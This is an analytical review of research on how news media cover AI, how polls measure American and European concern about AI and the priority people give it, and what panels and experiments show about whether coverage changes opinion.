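Many critics accuse journalists of uncritically repeating AI companies' promises. Nielsen made this case in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* when he was director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. His main evidence was the institute's 2018 study of British media, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject.

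The most direct test of the charge did not support it. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. They looked for extravagant promises, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity, and for disappointment, such as an article on IBM's Watson failing to live up to its publicity. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than extravagant promises. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five raised the prospect of massive job losses.

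These findings are compatible with Nielsen's, because an article can begin with a company's announcement and still be cautious about it. The American dailies also relied heavily on industry sources. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company or business and only eight cited an activist. A quarter cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 71% of those articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles that cited only people without a stake, or nobody. The choice of sources may not explain the whole difference, since a reporter who has already decided to write a critical article will look for critics.

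The year that Vicsek and colleagues studied also fell in a lull between the 2019 peak and the arrival of ChatGPT, so their results cannot show that coverage stayed sober in 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT, but also uncertainty about where AI was heading, and comparisons with nuclear weapons in all three newspapers.

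Magalhães criticized the journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which he thought served the interests of large technology companies, and for giving too little space to people who wanted to resist it. On this account, even an alarming article can help a company if it leaves readers thinking that nobody could stop the product.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
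| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and Horvitz | One American daily | 1986 to 2016 | Optimistic articles two to three times as common as pessimistic ones |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits dominant in 46% of articles, costs in 37% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Danger language in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% after |
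| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Online media worldwide | January 2022 to July 2025 | Positive articles most common, under 30% negative |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines only | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |

The choice of outlets can change the result even within one study. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 58% of *Wall Street Journal* articles mainly stressed benefits and 27% mainly stressed costs, while in the *Washington Post* 29% mainly stressed benefits and 50% costs. The *Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, which explains much of the overall lead for benefits. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

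Ryazanov and colleagues started from a list of the most visited news sites but removed those that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, because collecting their articles was technically difficult and raised legal and ethical problems. The *Wall Street Journal* is not among their 18 sites either. Their sample therefore shares no outlets with Vicsek and colleagues', and we can infer little from either study about readers of the outlets in the other.

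Results also depend on which part of an article researchers examine. Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Start-up raises $50 million to fight AI fraud". A study of headlines would probably count it as positive. Ryazanov and colleagues' software would find danger language in the same article, and a study of sources would record that the story came from a company. The European researchers also translated headlines into English and scored their tone. In tests on such translations, their software missed about a quarter of the negative ones.

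For these reasons, comparing the percentages in the table cannot show whether coverage became more positive or negative between 2016 and 2025. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Ryazanov and colleagues applied the same method to the same sites before and after ChatGPT, so their finding that danger became more prominent is more convincing than any contrast between their figures and another study's.

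### How much of the coverage concerns catastrophe

More coverage of AI may not mean much more coverage of the severe harms that safety funding aims to prevent. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to list the negative effects of AI in each article, and it found 47,731 in 16,312 of the articles. Of the six categories of effects, societal risks were the most common and risks to human existence came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

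Allaham and colleagues started this stage with links to 163,314 articles but could download only about a quarter of them, mainly because the rest were missing or required a subscription or registration. Still, other studies had similar findings. Vicsek and colleagues found only a few articles that mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, though their sample predates ChatGPT.

In Sweden, 11 of the 74 opinion articles made long-term or existential risk part of their main argument, against 31 that dealt with risks closer at hand. People from universities or industry wrote all 11, and a single mathematician wrote four. None of the articles by politicians or campaigning organisations took up the subject. A very small number of people can evidently keep catastrophe in a country's opinion pages, so articles on the subject are a poor guide to how many people are worried about it. (One of Bruinsma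 and colleagues had co-written two of the 74 articles, which the team gave to other members to classify.)

### Plant biotechnology, and who leads whom

Coverage of a subject can reach a record without the subject becoming a lasting scandal, as happened with genetically modified crops. Nisbet and Huge examined 767 articles on plant biotechnology published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. Coverage peaked at 155 articles in 2000, the year genetically modified animal-feed corn turned up in taco shells. Eight of those articles ran on the front page. That same year, the two newspapers ran 324 articles on the Human Genome Project and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute.

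Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to who wrote the articles. Business and science reporters wrote most of them and tended to focus on markets and regulations. Political and general reporters, who were more inclined to write about conflict, produced only 12% of the coverage from 2000 to 2002, compared with 25% of the 2001 coverage of stem cell research, which became a major national controversy. The corn story also competed for attention with a disputed presidential election. AI has had more political coverage from an early stage, and by 2023 parliaments, presidents and G7 leaders were among the main subjects.

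The corn story began with Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner who suspected that the corn had entered human food and sent taco shells to a laboratory. When the result confirmed his suspicion, he searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. A count of articles would show a burst of coverage after a discovery, but not that the same man had arranged both. A burst of AI stories could likewise begin with a company's publicity department, a campaign group or a reporter's own investigation, and the graph would look the same in each case.

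News coverage and searches don't always rise together. The GDELT Project recorded a peak in news about ChatGPT on 7 December 2022, with no matching peak in searches. Comparing the two doesn't settle whether journalists or the public lead.

A count of news stories contains no information about readers, so panel studies and experiments are needed to show whether coverage changes anyone's mind. In the case of the corn, polls taken at the time give some idea of the effect. Americans remained about as unconcerned as before, even though food companies recalled millions of boxes of taco shells and similar products.

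## What opinion surveys show about concern and about priority

More than half of Americans now say that the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The other possible answers are more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about this every year since 2021, so its series is the best record of how concern has changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives Pew's results up to June 2026.

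| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of its new level since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what these were. But the 2021 and 2022 results were almost the same, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the 2023 jump.

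Other repeated questions show a less steady trend. In a series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% by 2025 but rose to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Pew's and Gallup's results may differ because Pew asks about feelings and Gallup asks about effects. A nurse who finds a chatbot useful could tell Gallup that AI does as much good as harm, and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited about its future.

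In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The online polling company YouGov (2025) found a faster change. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June.

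Fear of unemployment does not explain that rise. YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI in June 2025, the same share as in July 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. Worry about work increased later. Gallup found that 27% of workers feared in 2026 that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

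Young adults' views have changed most. In the Gallup-Bentley series, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They use AI more than older people do, so using it has not reassured them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September and October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and during the public argument about a slowdown. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards and 9% opposed them. It also found that 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

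In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

These are large majorities, but most of them existed before the summer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63% of adults told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Navigator found the clearest increase, six points, but over ten months in which many other things happened.

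### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about human extinction in at least four ways, with very different results.

| What people were asked | Who and when | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | American adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How concerned they are about AI causing the end of the human race | American adult citizens, June 2025 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
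| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | American registered voters, May to June 2026 | 27% think it likely |
| Which three causes of human extinction are likeliest, from a list | Adults in nine Western countries, August 2025 | 9% to 16% choose robots or AI |

A question such as "how concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" mixes how likely people think extinction is with how much it would matter to them. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 may be very concerned because her children would die, while someone who thinks extinction quite likely may never worry because he expects it to be far off. Quinnipiac's wording also includes "could potentially", so respondents can express concern about a remote possibility. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

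The 27% in the poll that Jain reported is closer to such an estimate, but it may be too high. People who really think AI is likely to end humanity should usually include it among the three most likely causes, yet no more than 16% did so in any of the nine countries, which included the United States. Nuclear war was the most common choice in every country, at 53% to 65%. Some of the difference may reflect a change in opinion over the nine months between the surveys, and some probably comes from people who casually answered a question about AI and thought of other dangers only when they saw a list.

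Offering a middle option also changes survey results substantially. In the Gallup-Bentley survey, 52% answered that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% that it does more good. Quinnipiac's question has no such option, and 34% of its September respondents expected more good than harm. Roser compared five American surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, so the overall negative lean is much more reliable than any single percentage.

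Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents agreed that the benefits were greater and 37% disagreed. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them, which would have raised the share who agreed.

Changes in answer options can also make surveys hard to compare over time. In June 2025, YouGov found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society, and YouGov (2026) found the same share in March 2026. But in 2025 people could call the effects "very" or "somewhat" negative, whereas in 2026 the negative choices were "entirely" or "mostly" negative, and 27% chose "equally positive and negative". Someone who expects slightly more harm than good would find it easier to choose a negative answer under the 2025 wording, so the matching figures may not mean that the rise had stopped.

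The way pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with the same question and a random sample. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, although it selects and weights respondents to resemble the population. If the panel's bias stays about the same from month to month, YouGov's trends are more trustworthy than the percentages in any single poll.

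A sponsor can more easily influence the results when the questions are about policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative the group had chosen to offer. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose the workers, but the question mentioned a drawback only for the incentives.

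Quinnipiac's question on safety standards is a better test because it mentions a cost, slower development. It leaves out President Trump's objection about China.

### Parties and countries

Whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI depends on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in how many people thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll for the *Economist*, found a wide gap in how many called the risks very serious. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found a similar gap over whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

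| View | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | 85% | 84% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June to July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
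| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

Almost everybody sees some risk from AI, so Republicans and Democrats differ little on questions that count any degree of risk. They differ more when asked how serious the risk is or whether the government has done enough. Republicans may be reluctant to criticise a Republican administration. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

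The total in Pew's series has been steady since 2023, but Democrats and Republicans have also moved in opposite directions. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Among Republicans, who used to be the more worried party, it fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. The amount of news about AI cannot easily explain this split, since coverage rose and fell for everyone. People may have been adopting the views of politicians they support.

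Neither party has won much trust on AI, and many people rejected both in polls that made it easy to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow reported, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Pew's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest figure among the twelve policy areas it covered. An NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) had the Republicans at 20% and the Democrats at 19%. Trust appears higher in an April poll by Fox News (2026), in which 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans, but that poll made it harder to reject both.

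Opinion of AI is less negative in Europe, except in Britain. In August 2025, YouGov found that 38% to 39% of Britons and Americans had an unfavourable view of AI and 25% had a favourable one. In Spain, 21% had an unfavourable view and 37% a favourable one. Between 25% and 28% of people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain.

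Europeans do share the pessimism about employment. In each of the nine countries, the most common view was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, although at least two-thirds of workers were not worried about their current job. In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, more people also expected job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

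ChatGPT and its rivals reached these countries at about the same time, so the products alone can't explain the difference between Britain and Spain. National news coverage might explain it, but so might differences in the labour market or in trust in technology companies. A single survey also can't show whether the British have become more negative or always were.

### How low AI ranks

Concern about AI has not made it a leading political issue. When Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" at any point between November 2025 and September 2026 (Gallup 2026; Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). It reached 1% in December, April, August and September. The share stayed at or below 1% even after the break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that followed. In September, 13% named the cost of living and 30% named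 poor leadership and the government.

Replies about AI that Gallup filed under other headings probably add little to AI's share. Gallup's September table lists unemployment at 1% and "other non-economic" problems at 5%. Even if all those replies had been about AI, which is very unlikely, AI's share would have been only about 7%. Replies about "the economy in general", at 11%, might include a few more. Pew's open question in July 2026 supports the low figure. Pew asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

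The figure rises when pollsters name AI or let people choose more issues.

| Survey | What people did | Share choosing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Named the country's most important problem in their own words | 1% |
| *The Argument*, May to June 2026 | Gave their top two issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Picked five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% |
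| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |

A voter who ranks AI fifth, after prices, jobs, healthcare and immigration, counts towards Navigator's 21% but would probably not mention AI to Gallup. The surveys also took place in different months, while interest in AI was growing.

Blue Rose Research's ranking of 39 issues by their importance to voters seems to contradict the low figures. AI came 29th but had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasised that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

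But Gallup's respondents hardly mention those issues either. In September 2026, abortion and the environment each drew 1%, the same as technology, and guns drew less than 0.5%. Crime and taxes, which were about level with AI in Navigator's October survey, also drew 1% each from Gallup. So the different methods agree fairly well on where AI ranks. A ranking that places AI above abortion doesn't show how far both are behind the cost of living.

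The ranking is still useful because it can show movement near the bottom that Gallup's rounded percentages cannot. Navigator's question has the same advantage. The share who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation and the cost of living were still far ahead at 61%.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll with Jain before these increases, worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI. Jain thought the danger would remain theoretical until people saw the effects in their own lives. As evidence, they noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI has already had the most impact. Navigator's figures suggest that AI can become a higher priority before most people have suffered any direct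 harm, though it started from a very low level.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

### Whether opinion follows the news

If opinion followed Downs's cycle closely, public concern about AI would rise when news coverage of it increased and fall when coverage declined. Repeated survey questions allow a rough test of this.

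| Period | News about AI | What happened to opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 to 2023 | Steep rise | Pew's concerned share up from 38% to 52% |
| 2023 to 2025 | Occasional peaks and a fall in early 2025 | Pew's share down from 52% to 50%, Gallup's "more harm than good" down from 40% to 31% |
| March to June 2025 | Gradual decline | YouGov's "negative effect on society" up from 40% to 47% |
| 2025 to 2026 | Renewed rise | Gallup's share up from 31% to 39%, Pew's up from 50% to 52% |
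| March to September 2026 | Sharp rise from July | Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" down from 55% to 53% |

Only the Gallup series looks much like a cycle. In Pew's series, concern rose with the first wave of publicity and did not fall when publicity levelled off. YouGov's figures for spring 2025 are the clearest evidence against a close link between coverage and opinion, since people became more pessimistic while coverage was shrinking. The 13-point rise from December to June is unlikely to be due to chance, given a margin of error of about four points in each survey.

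Annual surveys can miss short-lived changes in concern. If a scare in January doubled the number of worried people and they had calmed down by May, a survey conducted every June would not detect the increase. The long-running article counts stop in July 2025, so the last two rows are based on the sequence of events rather than on a count.

In 2026 the priority people gave to AI changed more than their concern about it. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm stayed about the same, but the share of respondents in Navigator's surveys who put AI among their top five priorities tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, with most of the increase coming after August. Agenda-setting predicts this pattern. But an election was also approaching, and politicians and company heads were arguing about AI in public. Voters may have reacted to that argument, to the break-in itself or to what they had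 seen AI do at work, and they would have learned about much of this through the news in any case.

The 2023 jump in concern is similarly hard to attribute to media coverage. Pew's series has six readings and only one large change, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2023 would fit it equally well. Other possible causes include millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time that year, improvements in the models, and well-known scientists' warnings of catastrophe.

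### People who have heard more

Comparing people within a single survey avoids the problem of having few surveys over time. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that Americans who had heard more about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had more negative views of their effects. A quarter of Americans had heard a lot about data centres, half had heard a little and a quarter had heard nothing. One possible explanation is that news about data centres turns people against them.

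The result could also have other causes. Concern can lead to reading, as when a farmer who objects to a company's plan for a data centre beside his land starts reading about data centres. Living near a proposed site can also lead to both, because residents are more likely to see local news about it and to expect higher electricity bills.

Annenberg's results for AI in general show how misleading such comparisons can be. Its June and July 2026 survey recorded how much people had heard about AI and how they expected it to affect the country over ten years.

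| Group | Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expect a negative effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 89% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 30% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month | 91% | 29% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |

Between young and old people, the group that has heard more about AI is more negative about it, but between users and non-users, the group that has heard more is much less negative. Neither comparison isolates the effect of hearing about AI, because young and old people differ in many other ways, and people who dislike AI tend not to use it.

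Opposition can also grow without people saying they have heard more about AI. Between Annenberg's surveys of February to March and June to July 2026, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The change was similar among people who took part in both surveys. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same period, the share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%. Both of these changes were within the margin of error. Annenberg did not ask how much people had heard about data centres in particular, so local news about them may still have contributed.

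## Studies that can show cause: panels, experiments and accidents of timing

Americans who have heard more about data centres dislike them more, but this doesn't show that hearing about them causes the dislike, because exposure wasn't random. Trends over time have the same problem, since a startling new model can increase both news coverage of AI and worry about it.

Politicians can also start the coverage that later seems to influence them. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) cites research by Jonathan Mermin showing that influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television took up the crisis. Many people nonetheless credit television with pushing the United States to intervene there in 1992.

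The order in which groups turn their attention to AI is only weak evidence of cause. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI predicted later attention from Congress, and this was the strongest link between any two of the groups. The link held for AI in general and for its economic aspects, but not for its ethics. Schiff warns that such methods can only suggest causation. For example, a product announcement might prompt public tweets at once and a tweet from a senator's office three days later, even if nobody in the office had read the public's tweets.

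Before-and-after surveys have a similar weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a book talk at Harvard about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the talk had taught them something. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker can guess which answer the speaker would like. The audience was also very unlike the general public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the talk.

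Frequent surveys make it easier to date a change in opinion, if they are large enough. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that has questioned 11 Americans a day since April 2024, which gives comparable data from before and after any major event. But that is only 77 people a week, so a share near one half would have to move by about 16 points from one week to the next to stand out from chance.

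### Dutch readers and ChatGPT

A panel study follows the same people over time, so a researcher can check whether those who saw more coverage changed more than those who saw less. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, did this in the Netherlands during 2023. They collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT and surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times between January and October. After quality checks, the first survey had 1,212 respondents and the last had 750.

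The team estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how many days a week they read an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks. Someone who read *De Telegraaf* six days a week, in a month when it ran 20 such articles, would score 120 for that newspaper. The team then added up each person's scores for all the outlets and took the logarithm, so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate the results. They made similar scores for the tone of the articles.

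Coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Awareness rose from 56% in the first survey to 88% in the last. Among people who had not heard of it, the model predicted that 45% of those with low exposure to coverage (one standard deviation below average) would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The estimate controls for education, television and social media use, and enthusiasm for technology, but keen newspaper readers may still differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure.

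Exposure had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to change society, or on whether they expected it to make society better or worse. The second estimate is fairly precise. One standard deviation more exposure to negative articles went with a change of 0.01 standard deviations in that expectation, with a margin of error of about 0.08.

Dubèl and colleagues asked about reading habits only once, at the start, and did not know which articles anyone had opened. Errors of this kind usually push an estimate towards zero, although the same rough measure did detect the effect on awareness. A more serious limit is that the overall tone of Dutch coverage was stable and the share of negative sentences fell, so the study can't show what months of alarming news would have done.

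The effect on awareness matters little for safety funding, because people who give millions of dollars to AI safety already know about AI. A change in what people expect AI to do might matter, but the researchers did not find one.

### Headlines about extinction

Experiments assign what people read at random, which avoids the problem that people normally choose it themselves. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

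The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024 and involved 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each treated participant read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

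The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each result was still significant after they corrected for this.

| What people rated | Month | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
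| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
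| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point. That is a modest effect for five alarming headlines in a row, and few people see news that concentrated. The one result that supports the critics was a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the May experiment, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

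The title still claims more than the experiments can support. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about both at once. The critics also fear that concern about extinction will take up limited money and political time. A foundation that spends a dollar on preventing human extinction can't spend it on preventing biased hiring software. An experiment that asked people to divide $100 between the two causes would test this more directly.

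The control group is another weakness, because reading anything about AI might change people's answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a better comparison. It randomly assigned AI experts to different readings, including a *WIRED* article about AI that avoided existential risk.

### Which messages move people, and for how long

Several campaigners have tested which warnings make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations, and the result supports their argument that campaigns should talk about harms close to people's own lives.

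In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a larger test in Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the randomised trial, which measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about one of several harms from AI. On an index of this willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

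The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, like Google Trends. If so, the 14 means that extinction came far behind environmental harm, but we can't tell from it what share of readers the extinction message moved. The petition total also doesn't show which messages produced the signatures. What the newly willing people want matters too, because someone who signs over data centres' water use may be satisfied by a rule about water, which would do nothing to make an AI model safer.

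The only test here that used the break-in at Hugging Face is much weaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. One storyline worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the break-in, and ended with catastrophe. No randomly chosen group heard the same story without the break-in, so the test can't show how much the break-in contributed. It may have made catastrophe easier to believe, as Engagious thought.

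Most experiments measure opinions minutes after people read something, whereas a budget or a large grant can take a year to settle. Some effects last at least a few days. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which people worked for an "algorithmic boss" and some later read expert commentary on what AI might do to society. Those who read the commentary had significantly different opinions days later, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs. Good or bad experiences with the algorithmic boss did not change participants' views on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education.

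In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology and did not make them feel more at risk from it, although their support for progressive social policies rose. If the same is true of Americans, trying the product is unlikely to have caused the 14-point jump in American concern about AI between 2022 and 2023, and news coverage, expert warnings or the progress of the models are more likely explanations.

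### Emails to state legislators

All of those experiments concern ordinary people, who don't write laws or approve budgets. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, experimented on legislators. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators' offices about AI policy. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and the control group got only background on the think tank. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others emphasised ethics.

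Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked on links to further material, or registered for and attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and a story increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Emails about ethics and emails about competition did equally well. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures (roughly, those with better-paid members and more staff).

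The sample is large, and the study measured what people did, which is better evidence than an opinion on a scale. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and an assistant may have made it. The study dates from late 2021, according to the researchers' account on The Living Library. Emails about AI were fairly novel then. By 2026 a legislator's office may receive dozens in a week, and one more would probably have less effect.

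The experiment also shows that a think tank can get some attention from politicians without help from newspapers or voters. This is a reason not to assume that every AI safety bill began with a surge in publicity. Think tanks can also email donors' advisers, who may be more likely than legislators to read the attached report.

### Disaster relief and the Olympics

Competing news sometimes makes coverage of an event close to random, which approximates an experiment that researchers could not run themselves. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had struck India when there was less other news. Television covered it, and two days later the American ambassador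 declared a disaster, which released aid.

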